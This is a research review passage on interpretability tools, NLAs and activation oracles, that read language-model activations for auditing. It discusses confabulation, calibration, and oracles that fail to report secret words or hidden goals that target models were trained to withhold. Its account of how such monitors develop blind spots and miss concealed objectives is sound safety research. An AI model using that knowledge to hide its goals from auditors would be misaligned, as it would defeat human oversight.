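Lek and colleagues went on to change what the verbalizer gets rewarded for. They argue that the ordinary reconstruction reward misses some kinds of information. The reconstructor has to give a single vector $u$ as its answer, and both $u$ and the activation $h$ have a length of 1. Many activations could lead the verbalizer to write the same text $z$. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of those activations, the lowest error that any reconstructor can achieve is

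$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - u \rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

The text affects this error only through the average of the activations that fit it. Suppose activations are arrows that point left, right, up or down equally often. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of a left arrow and a right arrow is zero. The lowest possible error is therefore 2, the same as with no explanation, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for a true and informative statement.

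Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text together with a copy of the activation that has random noise mixed into it. The reconstructor has to estimate the noise, and the verbalizer's reward depends on how good the estimate is:

$$R(h, z) = -\frac{1}{2} \int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\, \lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z) \rVert^2 \, d\lambda$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_\lambda$ is the noisy activation, $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda$ is the log of the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose the noisy arrow lies somewhere between right and up. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the reconstructor can estimate the noise better. Over all noise levels, "horizontal" is now worth about $\log 2$ more than an empty explanation, which is the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

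The range of noise levels matters. If there is almost no noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation without the text. If there is almost nothing but noise, the task reduces to the old one of reconstructing the activation from the text alone. About 96% of the variation that separates good explanations from bad ones came from the levels in between.

The verbalizer's warm start and KL penalty stayed the same. Late in training with the new reward, the share of bad claims was near or below its level after the warm start, whereas with the old reward it had risen by up to 11 points. Writing defects increased by 0.23 to 0.32 per explanation, compared with 0.71 to 1.00 with the old reward. The table compares the released NLAs with the team's own runs, and its last column gives the judge's accuracy on 12 kinds of question about the source text.

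| Target model | NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released by Anthropic | 92.6% | 2.45 | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rerun, old reward | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released by Anthropic | 83.1% | 1.78 | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Rerun, old reward | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
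| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Rerun, old reward | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

The explanations stayed about as informative overall, but Flow-NLA did slightly worse at picking the true continuation for Qwen and Apertus, and at telling similar texts apart for Qwen and Gemma. Most of Flow-NLA's claims were still bad for all three models.

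### What the runs suggest about the cause

The comparison is the best evidence so far that the reward contributes to the growth in confabulation. The two kinds of NLA start from the same target models and the same sort of summaries, but the explanations deteriorate much less with the new reward. An informal experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also supports this. Their reward used the logarithm of the reconstruction error. When they removed the logarithm, training was slower but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE, so better reconstruction doesn't have to make the writing worse.

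It is less clear why the new reward helps. The example with the arrows is about information, not truth, and the new reward, like the old one, would stay the same if "horizontal" and "vertical" were consistently swapped. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may still favor unsupported wording. Perhaps some true details that added nothing to the old reward now add enough to displace invented ones, but the experiment doesn't test this.

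Other parts of the training changed along with the reward. The Flow-NLA reconstructor had a different warm start because it had to learn to remove noise. The team also scored explanations with a running average of recent versions of the reconstructor, instead of the current version used in the standard recipe, so that the reward would change more gradually. They report no run that combines this averaging with the old reward. They also say that differences between model providers and in how they ran the models limit how much they can attribute to the reward alone, and that automated judges gave all the grades.

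The new reward can explain at most the growth in bad claims, because at least two-thirds of the claims were already bad before reinforcement learning began. The ordinary Qwen NLA in the false-start experiment scored only 21% at that point. So whatever causes most confabulation is already present by the end of the warm start. It could be the summaries, which teach the verbalizer to supply details it can't read from the activation. It could also be forgetting, since supervised training on another model's text tends to cause more of it. No earlier verbalizer is available for comparison, because a copy of the model without the warm start produces nonsense when given an activation.

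The false-start experiment makes the summaries look more important. Both NLAs began as copies of the same model and went through the same stages of training, so there is no obvious reason for one to have forgotten much more than the other. Yet the ordinary NLA ended up about ten times as accurate. Dingeto's artificial setting shows that confabulation doesn't require forgetting. There, the verbalizer confidently filled in every slot of a template, including slots whose values hadn't yet appeared when the researchers recorded the activation. It got those right no more often than chance, and a verbalizer that had forgotten nothing would have done no better.

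But forgetting could still contribute, because changing the reward may also change how much a verbalizer forgets. Two verbalizers with the same KL penalty can still end up at different distances from their starting points. If the Flow-NLA verbalizers moved less, they may have forgotten less, which could be why they wrote better and invented less. Lek and colleagues don't compare the distances or test either kind of verbalizer on general tasks. The unfinished sentences and contradictions could come from a model losing its general command of language, or equally from a reward that doesn't depend on good prose. Giving the trained verbalizers ordinary writing tasks would help to separate these causes.

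The same two explanations could account for the declines that Bazzani and Mossing found. Dating a book from its style and naming a method for a mathematics problem both seem to draw on the verbalizer's general knowledge, while repeating a secret word or an added concept needs much less of it. The tests that need more knowledge are the ones where scores fell, as we would expect if the verbalizer were forgetting what it knew. Bazzani and Mossing's explanation, that the verbalizer still has the information but is rewarded too little for mentioning it, fits the scores just as well. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with a version of the biography test. They would take the verbalizer from step 500, briefly retrain it on books from some historical periods, and see whether its accuracy on the other periods quickly returns to its level at step 100.

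## Why do activation oracles give vague or invented answers?

An NLA explains an activation without a user prompt, whereas an activation oracle also gets a question. The question lets an auditor ask about what they want to know, but the oracle can also use it to guess an answer. When users tried released oracles on realistic tasks, about half of the answers were too general to check, and many of the specific ones were invented. In a separate experiment, some oracles ignored the question, which is the most direct sign so far that specialized training can damage an explainer. Most of the other bad answers can be explained without forgetting.

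### What users found

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released. Many of those oracles' earlier successes were on models fine-tuned to have a secret or an odd trait. Jakkli and colleagues mostly tested them on an ordinary model, Qwen3-32B, as it worked through problems in subjects such as geometry, logic and physics. The researchers asked the oracle whether the model was uncertain, missing information or considering alternatives.

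Claude Opus, acting as judge, classified 38 of 77 answers as vague or generic. Typically, the oracle answered that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any mathematics problem. Other answers were specific but wrong. While Qwen was counting ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle answered that it was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". "BANANA" is a common textbook example for counting arrangements with repeated items, so the oracle seems to have recognized the type of problem and filled in the rest from its own knowledge. On a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

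Correct answers were also hard to interpret, because the oracle could have recovered the nearby text and inferred the answer from it (text inversion). About 600,000 of its million training examples had trained it to recover nearby text. The team therefore designed three tasks in which the nearby text doesn't reveal the answer.

In one of these tasks, Qwen had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out any reasoning, and the oracle had to name the number Qwen was about to give. It kept answering "10" or "12", even when the right answer was 138 or −8369. The oracle may still have ranked the right number high among its likely answers, but the team didn't check.

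Another task tested whether the oracle could detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The team used moral dilemmas on which a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed Qwen's answer, although its reasoning never mentioned the user. The oracle distinguished these responses from ordinary ones with an AUROC of only 0.60 (guessing scores 0.5). A probe on the same activations scored 0.77, but the team tested it on the data used to train it. The oracle's score is also imprecise, because the test used only ten prompts with a hint and ten without.

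In the remaining task, Qwen got complete problems and versions with information missing, such as a question about a swimming pool that gave its area but not its length and width. The researchers had Qwen process the same neutral words, such as "That means we only need to", partway through each solution. The oracle, given the activations at those words, claimed that information was missing in 59% of the complete problems and 57% of the incomplete ones. It gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and almost never named what was missing. The team didn't report a probe for this task, so the activations at those words may not have differed between versions in any readable way.

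Text inversion also complicated a study of why reasoning models backtrack, or stop to reconsider. The team collected 2,300 cases where the reason wasn't obvious from the preceding text. About 10% of the oracle's answers were specific and correct. That fell to about 5% after the team removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text alone.

In a follow-up, the researchers edited Qwen's earlier reasoning so that it would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the words at the tested position the same. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases. All eight new answers restated a keyword from just before that position, so they may not show that the oracle was reading Qwen's state. For example, when Qwen had just written that its check covered only the units digit, the oracle answered that Qwen was unsure about the other digits.

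The oracle did better on multiple-choice questions. Given four possible reasons for backtracking, it chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at the tested position, though there were just 15 questions. It also detected a weak "pirate" vector that the researchers had added to Qwen's activations, before the change was visible in Qwen's text. In a workshop version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the team describes the problems as probably fixable.

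### A better training recipe

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix vague and invented answers with four changes to the training. They blame much of the vagueness on the LatentQA questions, which are about details of a planted instruction. The activations often don't contain those details, so the training can reward guessing.

For the replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of the target model's own reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations on that part. The first condition discourages text inversion and the second discourages guessing, as long as Claude correctly judges what the activations contain.

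The team measured the effect of each change with AObench, a set of 11 tests it built for activation oracles. Several, including the tests for sycophancy, missing information and arithmetic, come from the usability study. Another gives the oracle activations from identical words in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. The overall score is adjusted for chance.

| Change | What the oracle now gets | Effect on AObench score |
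|---|---|---|
| New questions | Questions about what the target model will write next in its reasoning | 0.244 to 0.310 |
| On-policy text | Text-recovery examples from the target model's own reasoning instead of web pages | 0.244 to 0.274 |
| More layers | Activations from five adjacent layers, at around 60% of the model's depth | About +0.05 |
| Stronger input | An added activation twice as long as before | Small gain |

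The four changes together raised the score to 0.435. The gain from more layers is uncertain, because a workshop abstract with the same title reports no substantial improvement from using several.

The researchers nevertheless call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial. The new oracle follows instructions better and gives checkable answers more often, which makes it less frustrating to work with. Its chance-adjusted specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. AObench's tests include specificity and obvious errors, so part of the rise in the overall score reflects ease of use. Oracles that the team trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. In many settings, a user could learn just as much by reading the target model's written reasoning.

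At first, the oracle also invented more as its answers became more specific. The score for avoiding hallucination fell when the team switched to the new questions, then recovered from 68.8% to 84.6% as they added the other changes. This score averages four tests, so it doesn't mean that 84.6% of the oracle's claims are true. Making answers less vague evidently doesn't always reduce invention. According to a user's model card on FriendliAI, the new recipe raised specificity from 0.614 to 0.858 on another model, but the hallucination score barely moved, from 0.747 to 0.738.

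Bauer and colleagues also found that the usability study may have underestimated the original oracle. Oracles built from Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of their content. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle answered correctly only 50% of the time, but the difference between the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. This bias toward "No" can't fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUROC.

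Oracles still have trouble matching a model that reads the transcript. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used a newer oracle for Qwen3.6-27B to detect behavior such as sycophancy, lying and cheating on coding tasks. The oracle's average AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.828 for a more capable model that read only the transcript. A version of Qwen trained to answer questions about its own conversations scored 0.907. This version processes the whole conversation, while an oracle gets only selected activations, so its advantage over the oracle may come as much from the input as from the training.

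### Oracles that ignored the question

The best evidence of overspecialization comes from an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who were instead testing whether NLA training gives a model a general skill at reading activations. They took verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6 from four points in NLA training and fine-tuned each into an oracle on the LatentQA questions. For comparison, they trained other copies of Opus on simple text recovery, in which the model gets one activation and has to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens before it. They trained these copies on 16,000 to 3 million examples, then fine-tuned them on the same questions.

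All the oracles that started from verbalizers beat an oracle trained only on the questions. Those that started from text recovery were often about as good and took fewer resources to train. But on the CoT Hints test, the oracles trained on two million and three million text-recovery examples responded with attempted reconstructions of the preceding text instead of answering the question.

In this failure, the oracles seem to have lost some of their ability to follow instructions. They were copies of Opus 4.6, which can normally answer a plain English question in its prompt. The failure also appeared only after a lot of text-recovery training, which is consistent with that specialized training having weakened the ability. This loss would directly make explanations worse, since recovered text is shallow even when it is accurate.

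But the oracles may have kept the ability and used it less. The researchers report this failure on only one of their tests, so the oracles could apparently still answer questions in the other tests. They think the question training failed to override the habit of reproducing text. LatentQA has fewer than 17,000 examples, so if the researchers used it as published, text-recovery examples outnumbered questions by more than 100 to 1. The image-reading model that answered "The airplane is 8" had a similar problem, and it could still recognize the airplane. Briefly retraining the oracles on other kinds of question, as in the biography test, would help show whether they kept the ability.

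Text recovery doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. Karvonen and colleagues mixed it with the other training tasks instead of doing it first. In one comparison, they kept the total at 400,000 examples and used 60% of them for text recovery. Most scores went up, even though this left fewer questions to learn from. The order of training may therefore matter more than the task, although their oracles also saw much less text recovery than the ones that ignored the question.

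Bauer and colleagues observed forgetting more directly when they trained on one task at a time. The oracle got worse at tasks that weren't in the current group, so they recommend that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from other tasks. They saw this forgetting on other oracle tasks, but didn't test whether the oracle had also lost abilities that the original model had before oracle training.

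Oracle training may weaken a model's other trained behaviors. Jakkli and colleagues questioned oracles built from Qwen about three topics that Qwen models censor, including the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The oracle's answers revealed the censorship in 7 of 9 cases without activations and in 5 of 9 with them. The team concludes that the fine-tuning had partly removed the censorship, which would have made the oracle more forthcoming. But an ordinary copy of Qwen also revealed the censorship in 5 of 9 cases when it read the conversation as text, and the numbers are too small to establish the team's conclusion.

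### Bad answers without forgetting

The wording of a question can invite a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple wording changes shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. For example, a question could ask why the assistant gave an answer, or whether it did so out of ethical concern. The second version suggests a motive, so an oracle can answer yes without using any information from the activation. In another case, an oracle invented a motive about making a brand name memorable, although the conversation was about bypassing electronic locks.

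This is one reason the team gives more weight to unprompted content in an NLA's explanation than to an oracle's answer to a direct question. If an auditor asks an oracle whether the target model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can easily guess "yes" from the question alone. An NLA explanation that mentions Russian was produced without that cue.

Some of the sensitivity to wording comes from a bias toward one answer. Bauer and colleagues found that rewording changed accuracy more than AUROC, which suggests that it often affects how readily the oracle says "Yes" more than how well it tells the cases apart. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) guards against a related bias by asking an oracle whether the target model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", repeating the question with the options swapped, and averaging the results.

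An oracle may also guess because it was never trained to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this is why theirs often answers when its confidence is low. The repeated "10" and "12" look like the blind guesses that Kang and colleagues found in models trained on unfamiliar questions.

Jakkli and colleagues tried to give the oracle an alternative to guessing by adding "if no say not sure" to a question about whether the target model was uncertain. The oracle frequently replied that the model was uncertain about its calculations. This wasn't a fair test of whether the oracle could say when it can't tell, because the instruction confusingly made "not sure" the reply for a model that was sure. Training on questions whose correct answer is "I can't tell from this activation" would be a better remedy than an instruction in the prompt.

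Sometimes the oracle doesn't have the information it needs to answer. In a backtracking test on Qwen3-8B, Bauer and colleagues gave the original oracle only the last activation before the model reconsidered, and its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 2.10 when it received the last 50 activations. Qwen3-8B did about as well reading the full text as the oracle did with 20 activations. The oracle also hallucinated less as it received more activations, roughly in proportion to their number.

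The choice of layer can make an even larger difference. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B to find secret words that target models were withholding. The oracle named the word 6% of the time from activations halfway through the model and 41% of the time from activations three-quarters of the way through, although it had been trained on both layers. The same oracle gave both sets of answers, so forgotten general knowledge can't explain the difference.

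### Telling good answers from bad ones

An oracle that is often wrong could still be useful if users could tell which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, using four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They chose the secret-word task because every answer is clearly right or wrong, and because the word never appears in the text, so the oracle can't find it through text inversion. They used 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and method.

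To measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, the team sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$, $n$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of answers in the band that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. An oracle that always gives 100% confidence but is right 22% of the time has an error of 0.78.

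A method could achieve a low error by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the oracle's overall accuracy. The team therefore also measured AUROC, here the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the oracle gave to its answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
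| Share of 20 sampled answers that agree | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of "very high" among five labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Relative probabilities of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence number that the oracles wrote didn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B was more confident on average when it was wrong. Ordinary chat models also tend to write high numbers whether or not they are right, so this overconfidence needn't come from the oracle training. The probabilities of the five confidence labels did give some information about whether an answer was right, even though "very high" was nearly always the most likely label.

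The last method, forced choice, compares only the 20 possible secret words and picks the most probable one. It improved accuracy on every oracle and more than doubled it on two. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers had named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, often repeating a word from the question. Forced choice found the right word in 32% to 48% of these cases, compared with 5% for random guessing.

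So the oracles had often extracted information about the secret word but left it out of their answers. Torrielli and colleagues' explanation is that possible wordings compete, and generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right one. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that an oracle can't read an activation. Tests for forgetting should check the probabilities of the possible answers as well as the oracle's text.

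Forced choice needs a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective won't have. For free text, agreement between sampled answers was the most reliable measure of confidence, and the team could tune it with only five known secret words. In their own secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded four-fifths of the cases. Such a filter works only if the oracle's errors vary from sample to sample, so it would not catch an oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem.

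## Can an oracle become unable to report one concept while still reading others?

Apparently it can, at least in an artificial setting. Earlier studies that used oracles to find secret words trained them only on activations from the original model, before anyone gave it a secret. An auditor may not have that option, because if a model picked up a hidden goal during its main training, no clean copy exists. The obvious choice is then to train an oracle on the suspect model's own activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this made the oracle much worse at naming the secret, even though it had practiced on the kind of activations it would have to read.

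### Same recipe, different activations

Bersia and Gaintseva's target models are versions of Qwen3-8B that play a word game Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had used to study hidden knowledge. Each target has one secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") and gives clues to the word without writing it. They call these targets cooperative. They also trained strict targets, which refuse when someone tries to extract the word.

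They then trained oracles with the standard recipe and the same training tasks, changing only the model that supplied the activations. For some oracles this was the original Qwen3-8B, and for others it was a target with a secret. To test each oracle, they gave it activations from a target's reply and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?"

The clearest results come from cooperative targets that had trained only on the word game and were giving hints. The oracle trained on the original model named the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a target with a different secret managed 71%, and those trained on a target with the same secret managed 35%. The total loss of 59 points therefore has two parts:

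$$94 - 35 = \underbrace{(94 - 71)}_{23,\ \text{any secret}} + \underbrace{(71 - 35)}_{36,\ \text{same secret}}$$

Some of the wrong answers were near misses, such as "tree" for "leaf". Counting those as correct raises the scores to 99%, 86% and 51%.

For each of the five words, the oracle trained on that secret did worse than all four oracles trained on other secrets. If training on the same secret made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 3,000. The worst case was "leaf", which the leaf oracle named 14% of the time and the other four named 31% to 67% of the time.

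### Is the other part of the loss general?

The paper describes 94%, 71% and 35% as averages over several kinds of prompt, but they match its detailed results for hints alone. Results for the other prompts differ. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the exact word.

| What the target was doing | Oracle trained on the original model | On a different secret | On the same secret |
|---|---|---|---|
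| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Responding to a request to think of the word but not reveal it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed, neutral reply to a request for a hint | 68% | 4% | 0% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the four kinds of prompt that involve the secret, training on a non-matching secret-keeping model lowers the score from about 80% to 44%, and training on the matching one lowers it to about 18%. The 36-point loss common to both is larger than the additional 26-point loss from training on the matching model.

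The neutral replies are the most informative because a reply such as "I understand" contains no clue to the word. When there is a hint, the oracle can easily find the word by recovering the hint's text from the activations and solving the clue. On neutral replies, the oracle trained on the original model still named the word 68% of the time, but the oracles trained on secret-keeping models almost never did, whichever secret they had trained on. Much of their remaining ability to read other concepts may therefore have come from solving hints.

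This could be a general decline in the oracles' abilities, but we can't tell from the study, because it tested them only on secret words. They might still judge the sentiment of a movie review as well as before. Extra fine-tuning can't be the cause, since all the oracles had the same amount. Perhaps all models that play the game share some trace of it in their activations, and an oracle trained on one of them learns to ignore that trace. The oracle would then do poorly on this whole family of models but keep its other abilities.

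The loss was smaller when ordinary conversations made up half of the targets' training data. The three scores were then 78%, 73% and 66% on hints, and 84%, 33% and 15% on neutral replies. The loss was still large on neutral replies, where the text gave no clues.

### Present in the oracle but missing from its answer

An oracle might fail to name a word because it never extracts the word from the activations, or because it extracts the word but doesn't output it. Bersia and Gaintseva looked for the word inside the oracles in three ways, and all three results support the second explanation.

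They first trained linear probes on the oracles' activations to identify which of the five secrets the target had. For hints, the probes were right about 93% of the time in the late layers of the oracles trained on secrets, and 94% in the oracle trained on the original model, compared with 20% for guessing. These figures cover all five words together, but even if every error were on the oracle's own word, the probe would have identified that word at least 65% of the time.

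However, the probes may have been recognizing the target models instead of the words. Activations from each target appeared in both the training and the test data, and every fine-tuned model has quirks that a probe can learn. This is a serious possibility because the probes still scored 60% to 70% for unrelated questions, even though no oracle ever named the word there.

The second method applies the oracle's output layer to its activations partway through, to see how it would rank each word if it stopped there. The researchers compared the secret word's rank in an oracle trained on a secret with its rank in the oracle trained on the original model, at each layer $\ell$:

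$$\Delta_\ell = \log_{10} \frac{\text{rank}_{\text{secret}}(\ell)}{\text{rank}_{\text{original}}(\ell)}$$

A $\Delta_\ell$ of 0 means no difference, and a value of 1 means that the word ranks ten times lower. The difference was small in the early layers, became noticeable around the middle and grew sharply toward the end. At layer 33, for hints from the leaf model, the oracle trained on the original model ranked "leaf" about 3rd out of some 150,000 tokens, while the leaf oracle ranked it about 8,800th, a $\Delta_\ell$ of 3.5. The leaf oracle ranked the other four secrets between 13th and 47th when reading the models that had them.

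The gap was much smaller in the oracles' actual answers. For hints, the leaf oracle typically ranked 23 tokens as more likely than "leaf", while the other four ranked only 1 to 6 tokens as more likely than their own words. Forced choice might therefore recover many of these words too, as it helped Torrielli and colleagues find secret words that oracles had left out of their answers.

The third method is the most convincing because it changes the oracle. The researchers removed the LoRA addition from six layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the oracle's own secret word by a factor of 1.5 to 3 for each of the five words. The average rose from 0.23 to 0.47, compared with about 0.67 for the oracle trained on the original model. Removing it from the first six layers lowered the probability almost to zero. So the early part of the addition is necessary for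 reading activations at all, while the middle part lowers the probability of the right answer.

The oracle seems to have kept this ability but stopped using it. But the test used only 20 sets of activations per word, and the researchers didn't check whether the removal also helps an oracle name other secrets. The restored average of 0.47 is close to the 0.43 for oracles trained on a different secret. The removal may have repaired the concept-specific loss, the shared loss or some of each.

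A later post, *When Activation Oracles learn not to read*, warns that the failing oracles are usually confident, so their uncertainty can't be relied on to reveal the failure. In an example that the paper presents as representative, the leaf oracle read hints from a leaf model and gave its top word a probability of 0.86 and "leaf" only 0.28. An auditor would see a confident wrong word and no sign that the oracle had omitted the right one. On average, though, the oracles trained on the matching secret spread their probability more widely on hints than the oracle trained on the original model did, so uncertainty might sometimes give a warning.

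### Two secrets, and targets that refuse

Some target models may be harder to read than others. To rule this out, the researchers trained a target with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", and gave its activations to several oracles. The table shows the average probability each oracle gave to the two words when the target was giving hints.

| Oracle trained on | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
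| The leaf model | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| The moon model | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Compared with the oracle trained on the original model, the leaf oracle assigned 82% less probability to "leaf" and 25% less to "moon". The moon oracle assigned 55% less to "moon" and slightly more to "leaf". The paper states that the moon oracle gave "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", but its figures contradict this. The drops are still real, and they must come from the oracles because every oracle read the same activations.

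The evidence from strict targets is much weaker. For strict targets trained only on the game, the three scores on hints were 44%, 39% and 37%. The wave oracle did better on its own word than the oracles trained on other secrets, with 29% against 20% to 27%. The strict targets nearly always refused when the word was demanded, and no oracle ever named it in those cases. These results are little evidence about whether the blind spot exists there, because the comparison oracle never showed the ability that would have been lost. This is unfortunate, because a model that refuses to talk about its secret is closer to what auditors worry about than one that gives clues.

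### Why a general benchmark would miss it

An oracle's inability to report one concept barely affects its average score, so it is harder to notice than a failure to respond to any question. If a benchmark tests an oracle on 20 secret words and the oracle loses 36 points on one of them, its average falls by 1.8 points. The effect would be smaller in a broad suite such as the one Bauer and colleagues built, where secret words are only one task among many.

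Adding more words to the benchmark wouldn't solve the problem, because the auditor doesn't know which word the target model is hiding. The auditor could plant other secrets in copies of the target and check that the oracle finds them, but the oracle could pass that test and still miss the original secret. A safer check is to compare the oracle's answers with those of an oracle trained on a different version of the model, if one exists.

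Nobody knows how common such blind spots are. The study used one base model, five everyday nouns and planted secrets. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that how well interpretability tools can read a planted trait depends strongly on how researchers trained it into the model. NLAs normally train on the target's own activations, so they could have blind spots too, but no one has run this test on them. An NLA did report a planted motive in Claude Haiku 3.5, which suggests that a blind spot isn't inevitable.

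### Why might an oracle ignore the concept it sees most?

One conjectured explanation is that the oracle learns to treat a constant signal as background. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each trained on a single narrow subject, including six with secret words. The training shifted the models' activations in a recognizable direction, even on random web text. Minder and colleagues suggest that a model can reduce its error by always representing what all its training examples share. Mixing unrelated data into the training set mostly removed the shift.

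Now suppose an oracle trains on activations from the leaf model, and that each consists of a part $x$ that varies with the text and a constant trace $c$ of the secret. We can write the oracle's score for answering "leaf" as

$$s_{\text{leaf}} = w \cdot x + w \cdot c + b$$

where $w$ is the direction that the oracle reads as "leaf", and $b$ is a correction that training can adjust. If $w \cdot c$ is 5, the trace adds 5 to the score for "leaf" on every training question, including questions about movie reviews and verb tenses. That makes the oracle's answers worse, and training can fix it by setting $b$ to −5. When someone later asks for the secret word, the correction cancels the very signal that would have given it away. The score for "moon" never needed such a correction, so the oracle can still read the moon model.

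The targets' activations give some support to this conjecture. On unrelated questions, the average difference in activations between a pure word-game target and the original model still pointed toward the secret for four of the five words. Those four ranked between about 350th and 3,800th, while a random word would rank about 75,000th. The traces were much fainter in cooperative targets that had also trained on ordinary conversation, and the blind spot was smaller on those targets. But "book" left hardly any trace, ranking about 47,000th, and matching secrets still lowered its score on hints by 33 points, compared with 35 to 39 for the other words. If the conjecture were the whole explanation, the drop for "book" should have been smaller, unless this method of ranking words missed its trace.

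A simpler explanation is that each oracle inherited its target's training never to write a certain word. The paper's appendix describes each oracle as a LoRA addition to plain Qwen3-8B, but the main text calls it a copy of the target model, and the later post describes the oracles as trained "on top of a subject". In the software of Karvonen and colleagues, the same weights serve as the target with the LoRA addition switched off and as the oracle with it switched on. If Bersia and Gaintseva kept that arrangement, the leaf oracle was built on a model trained never to write "leaf", which would explain why it didn't write the word either. The layer test is some evidence against this, because removing part of the oracle's own addition helped, whereas the effects of the target's training would have stayed in the weights underneath. Researchers could settle this by starting an oracle from plain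 Qwen3-8B and adding the same "leaf" vector to all its training activations. If that oracle also stopped reporting "leaf", a constant signal would be enough to cause the blind spot.

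## How much general ability does an explainer need?

Forgetting can make explanations worse only if the model needs the forgotten abilities to write them. The evidence suggests that explaining activations does require general ability, but that resemblance to the target model often matters more. Larger explainers usually do somewhat better, but a small copy of the target can beat a much larger model, and very little training can teach a model to name a secret word from an activation.

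### How much can the model read already?

The LoRA addition that turns Qwen3-8B into an activation oracle has about 175 million parameters. In a preliminary forum post, a researcher replaced it with steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that the software adds to the model's activations as it runs. Each of the 36 layers gets two of them, one after each of its main steps, and each vector has 4,096 numbers:

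$$36 \times 2 \times 4096 = 294{,}912$$

The vectors are about one six-hundredth the size of the LoRA addition and 0.004% the size of the model, and they are the same for every input. They can push the model toward treating the placeholder as something to describe, but they can store little about what particular activations mean, so most of the interpretation must come from the frozen weights.

The steering-vector oracle, trained on nearly the same data as the standard oracle, found secret words almost as well. It was clearly worse at recalling facts that the target model had learned about invented people, such as their favorite foods. It answered 6.8% of the open-ended questions correctly, or 11.5% when the researcher primed the target model before recording its activations. Karvonen and colleagues got about 5% from untrained open models and about 14% from fully trained oracles in their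 own version of the test.

So Qwen3-8B may already have most of the skill needed to read a single prominent concept, and fine-tuning may mainly get the model to use it. This is consistent with Bauer and colleagues' observation that most of the gains from their oracle training appeared in the first 10% of it. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* inspired the steering-vector oracle. It used the same kind of vectors to make a model trained only to predict text behave like an assistant. But these results are informal, and the steering-vector oracle is a single experiment on one model. It also seems more sensitive than the LoRA oracle to which text the activations come from.

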